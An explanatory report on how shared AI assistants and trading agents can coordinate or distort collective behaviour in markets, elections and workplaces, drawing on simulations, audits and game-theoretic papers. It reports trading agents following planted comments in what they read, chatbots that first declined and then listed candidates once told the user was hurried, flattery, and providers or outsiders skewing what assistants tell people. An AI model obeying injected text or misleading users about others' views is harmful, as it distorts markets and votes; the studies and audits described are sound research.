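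Cryptocurrency markets also provide a large record of AI agents trading real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed 3,505 agents for 21 days early that year. Each had its own user's money and instructions, but all ran on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and traded the same 12 tokens. Such a market would be a good place to measure whether agents buy and sell together, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026) found no study that had applied standard herding measures to live agent trading.

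### Better models with more similar errors

Simulations allow a more direct test of correlated trading because researchers know what the asset is worth. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They estimated how strongly each model reacted to the gap between an asset's price and its value, then compared the parts of the trades that this gap did not explain. The unexplained parts were more similar between models that scored higher on general ability tests. Pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies, though seven models give only 21 pairs.

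If such deviations were independent, they would cancel out in a large enough crowd. But Ross and colleagues estimated that the average of even an unlimited number of agents drawn from these models would still have about half the variance of a single agent.

They then simulated a market for a single asset, replacing traders who acted at random with copies of one language model. With accurate information, more AI agents brought the price closer to the asset's value. The result reversed when every agent saw eight comments claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market of only AI agents, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily models follow instructions in the material they read.

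Mixing models may help less than expected, because some may not trade on a given day. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three families of small models. Adding explanations to a facts-only announcement of layoffs raised the share of orders placed by Mistral's agents from 17.5 percent to 57 percent. It also shifted the group's trading, across 30 pairs of simulated markets, from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

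### Selling by rule

Many investors also use automatic rules that sell when prices fall or become more volatile. These sales can trigger more sales, as in a run, although nobody has to think about what others will do. Suppose that every fall of 1 percent triggers sales that push the price down by a further 0.5 percent. The total fall is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 percent. In general, if each fall causes a further fall *k* times as large, and *k* is less than 1, the total fall is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first one.

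In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage clients' money in a market of 20 stocks. The agents followed programmed rules and were not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose, and 30 percent sold half of a client's shares after a loss of more than 15 percent. In the main version, agents managed 5 percent of the market, and one provider served about 80 percent of clients.

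The table shows how different measures changed the severity of the worst five-day falls caused by the agents.

| Measure | Change in severity |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large AI providers | No clear change |
| Different settings for each client's selling rules | −52% |
| Spreading sales over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' trading on days when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
| The last three measures together | −63% |

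Using more providers made opinions about individual stocks more varied. But an agent that preferred one stock usually sold another to buy it, so these opinions had little effect on the market as a whole. The selling rules mattered more because they made agents sell everything at once. Varying the settings worked best for rules that responded to volatility, while slower selling worked best for rules that responded to losses.

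Kohli also replayed the stock market crash of 2020 with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the crash by an average of 8.6 percentage points without the three measures and 2.5 points with them, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

Having several providers still limited the damage when one of them made a mistake. When a provider with 80 percent of clients misread the news, prices fell by up to 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when the mistake came from one of ten equal providers. The number of providers hardly mattered when they all made the same mistake. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that such shared mistakes could become more common as models improve.

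The finding about providers depends on how Kohli's simulation assigned the selling rules. It assigned them separately from the providers, so a client who changed provider kept the same rules. If each provider's assistant recommended its own rules, using several providers might make selling less synchronised after all.

In another theoretical model, from *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026), more varied forecasts did make markets steadier. Funds in that model use forecasts to decide how much to lend in total, so shared errors directly change how much money flows into or out of a country. Varied AI advice may therefore protect a market more when it is about how much to invest than when it is about which stocks to buy.

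## Voting and collective action

Voters may switch candidates because a good argument persuades them to like another candidate more, or because they hear that hardly anyone else will vote for their favorite. The second case is coordination, because only the voter's expectations about other people have changed. Researchers have mostly studied whether AI assistants persuade voters and whether the assistants' advice fits voters' views, so little is known about how assistants affect these expectations.

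### Why voters desert weak candidates

Suppose three candidates compete for one seat, and the one with the most votes wins. A has 40 percent support. B and C have similar programmes and 30 percent each, and their supporters would much rather see either of them win than A. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins. If more than a third of C's supporters move to B, B passes 40 percent and wins instead, and C would win if enough of B's supporters moved to C. The two groups need to settle on one candidate, although each would prefer it to be their own.

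Strategic voting means voting for someone other than one's favourite to influence the result. Maurice Duverger used the idea in *Political Parties* (1951) to explain why countries that elect one member per district by simple plurality tend to have two large parties. Small parties win a smaller share of seats than of votes. Their supporters notice that they are wasting their votes and move to whichever large party they dislike less.

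Gary Cox analysed this as a game in *Making Votes Count* (1997). A single vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie, so a strategic voter has to judge which ties are likely. Suppose a supporter of C values a win by C at 1, a win by B at 0.8 and a win by A at 0. If a tie between B and C for first place is too unlikely to matter, this person should vote for B when a tie between A and B is more than 1.25 times as likely as a tie between A and C. Once polls put B a few points ahead of C, that condition probably holds. Some of C's supporters then switch to B, which weakens C further and gives the rest more reason to switch.

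Cox showed that there can also be an equilibrium in which B and C stay level, because their supporters cannot tell which of them to desert. A then wins against the wishes of 60 percent of voters. A shared belief among these voters about who is in third place is enough to prevent this, even if nobody persuades C's supporters that B is better.

An assistant could supply that belief. Let *q* be the share of B's and C's supporters who ask it which of the two can beat A and vote accordingly, and let *r* be the probability that it names B. B gains 30*qr* percentage points from C and loses 30*q*(1 − *r*) to C, so B's share of the vote is

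30 + 30*q*(2*r* − 1).

| B's share of the vote | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% follow the assistant | 30% | 34.8% | 39.6% | 42% |
| 80% follow the assistant | 30% | 39.6% | 49.2% | 54% |

When the assistant names each candidate half the time, as many voters switch from B to C as from C to B, so neither candidate gains, however many people follow it. If 40 percent of voters follow the assistant, B narrowly loses even when it names B nine times out of ten. A smaller shift could still decide the race if it happened early enough to show up in a poll, because C's remaining supporters would then see that C was behind and could switch to B.

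An assistant that only matches people with the candidate closest to their views would not help. It would send B's supporters to B and C's supporters to C, and A would win.

### The Dutch test

Most audits of voting advice have tested how well chatbots match voters with parties. Websites in several countries already do this. The Dutch tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask people about 30 questions and compare their answers with the parties' positions.

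Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared chatbots with these tools. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). It based the profiles on statements from the two websites and asked each chatbot for its top three parties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). Every party had the same number of profiles, so accurate advice would have put each party first about equally often.

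When chatbots gave voting advice, two parties came first in more than 56 percent of cases, and with one chatbot in more than 80 percent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30 percent for Geert Wilders's far-right PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. The chatbots put the centrist D66 and the conservative-liberal VVD first much less often. They almost never put the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB first, even when a profile matched one of those parties exactly. The authority called this a vacuum cleaner effect, because one party on each side sucked up most of the profiles near it.

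Forecasters also expected these two parties to win the most seats. An assistant coordinating voters on the left and on the right might have given much the same advice. But Dutch voters need such advice less than the voters in the example above, because parties get seats in proportion to their votes. By Cox's general rule, strategic voting leaves at most one more serious competitor than there are seats, which would be 151 for the 150-seat Dutch parliament.

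Dutch voters also vote strategically to influence who leads the next government. About half of GroenLinks-PvdA's 2023 voters chose it strategically, according to de Lange's *The 2025 Dutch elections*. Many of them also found D66 acceptable. During the 2025 campaign, D66 took over as the main challenger to the PVV, and 22 percent of the alliance's 2023 voters moved to it, equal to about 3.5 percent of all votes cast in 2023. D66 won with 16.9 percent, just ahead of the PVV on 16.7, while GroenLinks-PvdA finished fourth on 12.8.

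Progressive voters had thus gathered around D66, a party that the chatbots seldom put first. They had more visible signals to follow, including the polls and a televised debate that the party's leader joined after Wilders withdrew. Persuasion also played a part, since de Lange credits much of the shift to the leader's popularity and an optimistic campaign. The chatbots may still have influenced the vote. D66 led the PVV by 0.2 percentage points, and it would have lost that lead if one voter in 20 had asked a chatbot and one in 25 of those had switched from D66 to GroenLinks-PvdA. The authority tested the chatbots' answers but did not study how people voted.

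The authority asked the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice and said the measures they had announced earlier often did not work. A Dutch minister later told parliament that the findings were one reason for talks with companies that offer language models, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site.

### Audits in Germany and the United States

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used the views of 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's opinions on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them, then told it to choose a party for that person. They compared its choices with those of a simple formula that finds the closest party, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions.

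Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70 percent of voters. For slightly more than half, it chose a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for, and for about 12 percent it chose one further away. The improvement was larger among people with little interest in politics. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample, while the formula recommended it to 19 percent and 15 percent reported voting for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula.

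Most of the mistakes replaced one party with another on the same side of politics. The extra recommendations for the AfD went mainly to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. The Christian Democrats were Germany's largest party, so a simple preference for the leading party, which the Dutch results might suggest, does not explain Gemini's mistakes.

Small German parties also depend on coordination, because a party generally needs 5 percent of the vote to get its share of seats. The new party BSW missed that threshold in 2025 by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Gemini hardly ever recommended it. If many voters relied on an assistant like this, a party close to 5 percent could fall below it, and the people who still voted for it would get no representation. However, nobody in the sample received Gemini's advice. Atkinson and Saproza also asked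 Gemini about voters in batches of 20, while a real voter would chat alone and probably less systematically.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports an audit of whether ChatGPT gives voting advice when asked. Researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension put the same political questions to each user's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, both with memory on.

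Memory also moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. A Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question may therefore get less similar answers than they would without memory. That makes ChatGPT a weaker focal point for the whole electorate, although it could still help each party's supporters coordinate with each other.

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of five chatbots by the US broadcaster NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five at first declined to recommend candidates in New York races. When NPR told them that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to an invented liberal voter and an invented conservative, but none did so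 for an invented independent. OpenAI replied that the test did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude during one week in September.

General elections like these usually have only two serious candidates, so most of the coordination has already happened. Advice would probably matter more in a primary, where several similar candidates can split the vote.

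What assistants say about who is winning a race may matter more than any recommendation they give. Bot Mutiny reports that when researchers asked seven chatbots who was winning, all of them commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on the result. Users of competing assistants might therefore form the same belief about who has a chance, even if no assistant tells them how to vote. Someone who could move the market price might be able to influence that belief. Some models have also given information about public opinion for one candidate but not another. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which covers the 2024 presidential election, reports that an older Claude model declined to estimate public opinion of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump.

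Estimates of how many voters ask AI assistants about elections depend on how surveys define such use. Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates that 8 to 40 percent of US adults have used AI for election information. According to *Polistemics* (2026), up to 13 percent of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British election. If 13 percent of B's and C's supporters followed an assistant that always named B, B would reach only 33.9 percent, but C would fall to 26.1 percent, and a poll could easily detect that gap.

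All of these audits measured answers, and none followed people to see whether they voted differently.

### What persuasion experiments leave out

Experiments on political persuasion usually measure changes in people's own views rather than in what they expect others to do. Lin and colleagues (2025), cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, had people talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate and measured how far the participants' own support shifted. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests how language models influence users' views on proposals such as a US tax on the wealth of the country's richest citizens.

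Neither measure would register a voter who still prefers C but votes for B after learning that C is in third place. To detect that change, researchers would need to ask participants before and after the conversation how they expect others to vote, and then how they plan to vote themselves. A chatbot could have a large effect on people's expectations while barely changing their opinions.

### Opinions that people hide

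People have thresholds for open dissent, like those in Granovetter's riot, because speaking out is less risky when many others do it too. The economist Timur Kuran added that people often misrepresent their opinions to avoid trouble, which he called preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes people who weigh the discomfort of lying against the consequences of standing out. Everyone can see how many others object openly, but not how many would join them if a few more people did.

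Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. Each person who pretended to support the government made it look stronger to the rest. Once a few more people protested, others found it safe to join, and regimes that had looked stable fell within weeks.

Suppose 70 of a company's 100 employees privately oppose a new rule, but only 5 say so. Each of the other 65 would object openly if they expected at least 20 colleagues to do the same. If an assistant told only one of them about the 70, it would correct that employee's false belief about how many colleagues oppose the rule, but the employee would still join only five people by speaking up. The figure has to become common knowledge among the employees before it can reliably change what they do.

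Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that assistants could help people coordinate without a public announcement. Suppose everyone had an adviser that they rightly trusted, and these advisers reasoned in similarly reliable ways. A person whose adviser reached a conclusion could infer that other people's advisers had reached it too, and that those people would make the same inference. This could set off a cascade in which a large majority openly took a position. Goldhaber's example is public opposition to an uncontrolled race to build superintelligent AI, if such a race is dangerous.

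The argument depends on each user inferring other people's advice from their own, which is difficult when assistants adapt their answers to the user. Goldhaber lists flattery among the reasons for doubt. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50 percent chance that most colleagues share their opinion. If an assistant says "most people agree with you" 90 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false, hearing this would raise the employee's estimate to 90 percent. If the assistant instead said it 80 percent of the time when it was false, the estimate would rise only to 53 percent.

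When people hide their opinions in public, an assistant trained on what they publish may learn the views they pretend to hold and repeat them to someone who asks whether anybody else disagrees. People may be franker in private conversations with an assistant, and a provider could in principle count the opinions they express there. But if users suspected this and feared the consequences, they would have a reason to hide their opinions from the assistant too.

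### Making a minority look like a majority

The trust that Goldhaber hopes for would also let a dominant provider mislead people about each other. Suppose again that 70 of the 100 employees oppose the rule, but their assistant tells all of them that only 15 do. Opponents who would speak only if 20 others joined them would stay silent. The 30 supporters could speak freely, so anyone in the office would see many people in favour and hardly anyone against. A driver who hears a false traffic report finds out the same morning, but a false report about opinion can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In Salganik and Watts's music market, false download counts similarly became true for most songs.

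A provider could cause this without intending to. The distortions in the Dutch and German audits came from ordinary chatbots, and Atkinson and Saproza could not determine why Gemini favoured the AfD. Outsiders can also try to influence the answers. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found that campaigns and influence operations were writing material hoping that chatbots would repeat it.

Independent polls and the secret ballot offer some protection. People who keep quiet at work can still vote as they like, and the published result shows everyone how many agree with them. But secrecy does not protect strategic voters, because they are not hiding their opinions out of fear. If an assistant falsely reported that candidate C was far behind candidate B, C's supporters would have a good reason to abandon C, and the official count would then show C far behind.

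## What AI providers can choose for a whole population

A company whose assistant advises millions of people decides what advice a whole group gets, which no single user can do. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the provider as a player with its own goal and ask what it would recommend.

### A game between providers

In the model, people meet at random to play a game, and each follows the advice of one provider. For each role, such as buyer or seller, a provider knows what share of people it advises and what shares its rivals advise. It doesn't know who is meeting whom, because clients consult it in private. It chooses a rule for all its clients, such as telling every buyer to hold out and half of the sellers to give in, and tries to maximise its clients' total payoff.

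Online advertising already works somewhat like this. Advertisers set budgets and goals, but a buying platform chooses the bid for each ad space, and several of its clients may want the same space.

Shaki and colleagues proved that if every provider advises people in only one role, a single round has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game. Suppose one assistant advises only desk sellers and another advises only desk buyers. When the first changes its advice, its sellers behave differently but the buyers they meet do not, so the best advice for each seller is whatever that seller would do best to choose alone. Shared advice can still influence which existing equilibrium people reach, but it can't create a new one. A provider that advises both buyers and sellers can create one, because a change in its advice can affect both sides of the same meeting.

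Suppose two people in a prisoner's dilemma each lose 2 if they both cooperate and 4 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, that person loses 5 and the other loses nothing. Suppose also that one provider advises 90 percent of the people in each role and another advises the remaining 10 percent.

| Average payoff | Large provider's clients | Small provider's clients |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | −4 | −4 |
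| Only the large provider's clients cooperate | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| Everyone cooperates | −2 | −2 |

The second row is the only equilibrium between these providers. A client of the large provider usually meets another of its clients, and so averages 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. If the large provider told everyone to defect, its clients would mostly hurt each other and average −4. The small provider's clients can exploit the cooperators and rarely suffer from each other's defection. Everyone would defect without providers, so shared advice makes both groups better off, although the larger group makes most of the sacrifice this requires.

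### When size is an advantage

In a game where players win by joining the majority, the larger provider's clients do better. Three people each choose 0 or 1, and those who make the more common choice share a prize of 100. If each provider picks an option at random and gives it to all its clients, the large provider's clients win 34.7 on average and the small provider's clients win 21.3. When the providers pick different options, a client of the small provider wins only if at least one of the other two people also uses that provider.

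In this game, the prize stays the same however many people match, so the large provider's clients earn slightly more when the small provider picks the other option and fewer people share the prize. The large provider therefore has a reason to be unpredictable. The messaging town's problem is different because every additional user makes an app more useful. A small provider there could recommend the same app as the large one, and both groups of clients would gain.

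Shaki and colleagues also constructed a game in which a medium-sized provider does best. Ten people choose among 100 options, and people who choose the same option win only if there are exactly four of them. A provider's clients average 12.25 if it advises four of the ten, about 10 if it advises five, and nothing if it advises one. How a provider's size affects its clients depends on the game.

### Repeated play

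Many more outcomes are possible if providers interact repeatedly and care enough about the future. Shaki and colleagues proved that such providers can approximately sustain any payoffs they could jointly produce, as long as each gets more than the others could limit it to. In the dilemma above, the large provider can always secure an average of −2.3 for its clients, and the small one −4. Universal cooperation is better for both, at −2 each.

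The small provider would prefer −0.4, but it might cooperate if it expected the large provider to punish defection by telling everyone to defect. This would also hurt the large provider's own clients, and the theorem does not require the punishment to be worth carrying out.

Providers would also have to work out who broke the arrangement. If slightly too many people defect, everyone can see the total but not whose clients were responsible. In the proof, the providers take turns being inspected. At random moments, the inspected provider gives its clients a test instruction. If another provider is cheating, some of its deviations will coincide with these tests, and the two providers together will move more people than the inspected provider could alone. This clears the inspected provider, and inspection moves to the next one. If deviations are too frequent and nothing clears the inspected provider,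 the others punish it.

The procedure requires every provider to know how many people the others advise in each role, or at least the probabilities. Companies would have trouble learning this for any particular market. The theorem also allows outcomes in which the small provider's clients average about −3.1, much worse than under universal cooperation. It identifies outcomes that providers could sustain but doesn't predict which one they would choose.

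### Clients who disobey or leave

All of these results assume that clients follow the advice they are given. In the dilemma, though, a client of the large provider would gain by defecting alone, averaging −0.4 instead of −2.3. Shaki and colleagues defend the assumption with research in which people followed AI advice against their own judgment. In one study they cite, participants agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. But someone can accept a wrong answer without noticing the mistake, whereas a client in the dilemma can see the gain from defecting by comparing the payoffs. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, recommendations that players could gain by ignoring made no significant difference.

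The large provider's advice to cooperate would help its clients as a group even if only some of them followed it and everyone else defected.

| Share of clients who obey | 100% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of those who obey | −2.3 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −4.2 |
| Average payoff of those who disobey | n/a | −1.1 | −2.2 | −2.9 |
| Average payoff of all its clients | −2.3 | −2.5 | −2.9 | −3.3 |

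Even at 30 percent, the clients' average is better than the −4 they would get if everyone defected. But the clients who obey do worse than −4, and a provider that looked only at the average would miss this and count the advice as a success.

AI agents may obey more reliably than people, which would make the model fit them better. Human clients can also leave, and those who compared results in the dilemma would have a reason to switch to the small provider, because its clients do better than the large one's. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that a provider worried about losing users might have to guarantee something to each of them as well as raise the total.

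Maximizing the clients' total payoff can also mean sacrificing some clients for others. If each player lost 3 instead of 2 under mutual cooperation, the large provider would get the highest total by telling everyone in one role to cooperate and everyone in the other to defect. The first group would lose 5 each and the second 0.4 on average. The average loss across both groups would be 2.7, compared with 3.2 if all the provider's clients cooperated.

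Companies do not necessarily maximise their clients' total payoff, either. Shaki and colleagues argue that training on user feedback could push models towards doing so, because the feedback reflects user satisfaction. However, users who rate an answer right after reading it do not yet know how the meeting will go, and strangers who benefit from their cooperation do not rate the answer. Shaki and colleagues present their model as a possible future, not a description of current assistants.

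### Advisers who correct for the assistant

Other organisations can also influence an assistant's users, because anyone can ask it a question and learn roughly what it will tell other people. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies how an adviser could use this knowledge to offset the assistant's influence.

Suppose a cycling club thinks that a certain bicycle is worth $100 and knows that a popular assistant says $80. Sellers start with their own estimate of $100 and give every source equal weight. A seller who hears only from the club averages two numbers, while a seller who also asks the assistant averages three. The club must recommend one price to everyone, without knowing who will ask the assistant, and wants sellers to end up as close to $100 as possible. By Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, it should add to $100 the $20 difference multiplied by

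(1 + 1/*a*) × *ut* / ((1 − *u*)(1 + *t*)² + *u*).

Here *u* is the share of sellers who consult the assistant, and *a* is the weight they give the club relative to their own estimate, which is 1. The assistant's weight relative to the other two sources combined, *t*, is one-half.

| Share of sellers who ask the assistant | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club's recommendation | $100 | $106 | $116 | $120 |
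| Price asked by those who heard only the club | $100 | $103 | $108 | n/a |
| Price asked by those who heard both | n/a | $95 | $99 | $100 |

The club can correct for the assistant perfectly if every seller consults the assistant. If only some do, sellers who rely on the club alone ask too high a price. The club's average squared error is largest when 60 percent of sellers consult the assistant.

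An organisation such as a club can easily correct for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer. If the answers vary, it can offset only the part it can predict. The consistency that could make an assistant's suggestion a focal point therefore also helps organisations that want to move people away from it.

In the model, people take the club's recommendation at face value. But a seller who learned that the club recommended $120 for a bicycle it thought was worth $100 would have good reason to stop following its recommendations. The method also doesn't require the adviser's target to be accurate, so an organisation could use it to move people towards a number that suits itself.

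In a simple test, Liu and Sinchaisri asked 69 participants in a university course to forecast figures such as the number of applications for a city grant. The participants saw recommendations labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system and from a personal AI assistant, but the researchers had chosen the numbers in advance. When participants saw both recommendations, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the organisation's recommendation and 0.28 to the assistant's.

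In some later rounds, the organisation's recommendation missed the correct answer by the same amount as the assistant's, but in the opposite direction. The average error was 24.9 with this correction and 30.3 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5, so the correction may not have helped. It would have worked perfectly only if people gave the two recommendations equal weight and ignored their own first forecast. The researchers also knew the correct answers, which a real adviser would have to estimate.

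People differed greatly in how often they consulted the assistant. In each of ten rounds, they had to type a code within a time limit to see its recommendation. Twenty of the 69 never saw it, and three saw it every time. An adviser who knew which clients used an assistant could give users and non-users different recommendations. In the bicycle example, the club would recommend $120 to users and $100 to everyone else, and both groups would ask $100.

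### Sellers who want to be the suggestion

Sellers want assistants to recommend their products, and can try to influence those recommendations by publishing material for assistants to find. In the experiments described earlier, restyling a product page hardly helped, but claims of authority did.

A seller has more to gain from such influence when customers want to match each other. For example, a new class might have to choose between two equally good messaging apps. Half of the students consult an assistant, and 60 percent of those follow its suggestion. If the developer of app A raises the probability that the assistant names it from 50 to 60 percent, the app's initial share rises from 50 to 53 percent. But if students then switch to the more common app, A ends up with the whole class. A toothpaste maker with the same initial increase would gain only those three points, because its customers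 have no reason to match each other.

A seller can also make or sponsor an assistant. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get effective treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. None of the models is aligned with the doctor's goals, but competition between them may still produce good advice.

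Suppose two companies each value a drug at *h*, its value to the patient, and add 1 if the drug is their own. The companies' average value for each drug is then *h* + 0.5, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would. If both companies' models gave bad advice about which drug to use, better advice would raise the companies' average payoff, so at least one company would gain by offering it. Collina and colleagues proved that a user who evaluates all the models and picks the best one can do about as well in equilibrium as with a model that fully shared the user's goals.

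This works only if the providers' biases differ in ways that offset each other. If exercise would help the patient more than either drug, both companies still have a reason to favour a drug, and competition between them may not remove that bias. To test this condition, Collina and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers. A weighted combination of the models' answers could match people's opinions better than any single model did. This suggests that existing models' biases differ to some extent, but it doesn't show that the companies compete as the theory describes.

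The theory also has little bearing on coordination, because in it each user's payoff depends on their own choice and the facts, not on what other users choose. Competition might therefore lead to good drug advice for the doctor without helping a class agree on an app.

### Personal answers or one model for everyone

Competition can work differently when providers serve many kinds of users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that tailor their models to each user with providers that offer everyone the same model. When providers tailor their models, and a condition similar to the one in the drug example holds, every user does nearly as well in equilibrium as they would with a model that shared their goals and knew what all the providers know.

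The same condition is not enough when everyone gets the same model, because a provider may withhold information that would help some users to keep others from acting on it in ways the provider dislikes. Collina and colleagues constructed an equilibrium in which users learn essentially nothing useful. They also showed that with a shared model, the arrival of a new kind of user can remove existing users' protection, which does not happen when providers tailor their models.

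Providers may serve individual users better by personalising their advice, but this may also make it harder for users to coordinate. When people need to make the same choice, a personalised answer is a weaker focal point than one everyone receives.

### What the companies' published rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a new version organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

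According to a passage of the Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment.

This principle is hard to apply to a choice between two equally good apps. If an assistant compares them and lets each student decide, the class may split between them. If it always names the same app, the whole class may choose that one, even though every student was free to ignore the suggestion. Neither answer requires a view about what the class should do.

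OpenAI also does not want its models to act like the providers in Shaki and colleagues' theory. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Suppose a user in the dilemma asks how to lose as little as possible. An assistant that simply served this request would recommend defecting, and if everyone received and followed that advice, they would each lose 4. The assistant might also mention the harm to the other player, because the Spec asks models to consider the people their actions affect. OpenAI could still decide to favour cooperation, since it writes the rules and trains the models.

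Anthropic says in its corresponding document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), that it wants its model Claude to be helpful to the people it works with and to society. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour. Anthropic argues there that publishing the document lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, and that such transparency will matter more "as AIs start to exert more influence in society".

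A provider could also help people coordinate by publishing how its assistant chooses among equally good options. For example, it could announce that when users need to match, the assistant will name the most widely used option. Users who knew this rule could predict what other users would hear. The announcement would work only if the assistant followed the rule and enough people knew about it.

Companies' models do not always follow their published rules. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to check this, using responses from 16 models to 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model grades each response against a statement from a company's rules.

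Grading responses one at a time can miss their combined influence on a population. A single answer that recommends app A may be reasonable, but a million such answers could decide which app people use. To detect this, a test would have to ask an assistant the same question on behalf of many different users and count how often it names each option. The Dutch data protection authority did something similar in its audit of voting advice and found a vacuum cleaner effect that no single answer would have revealed.
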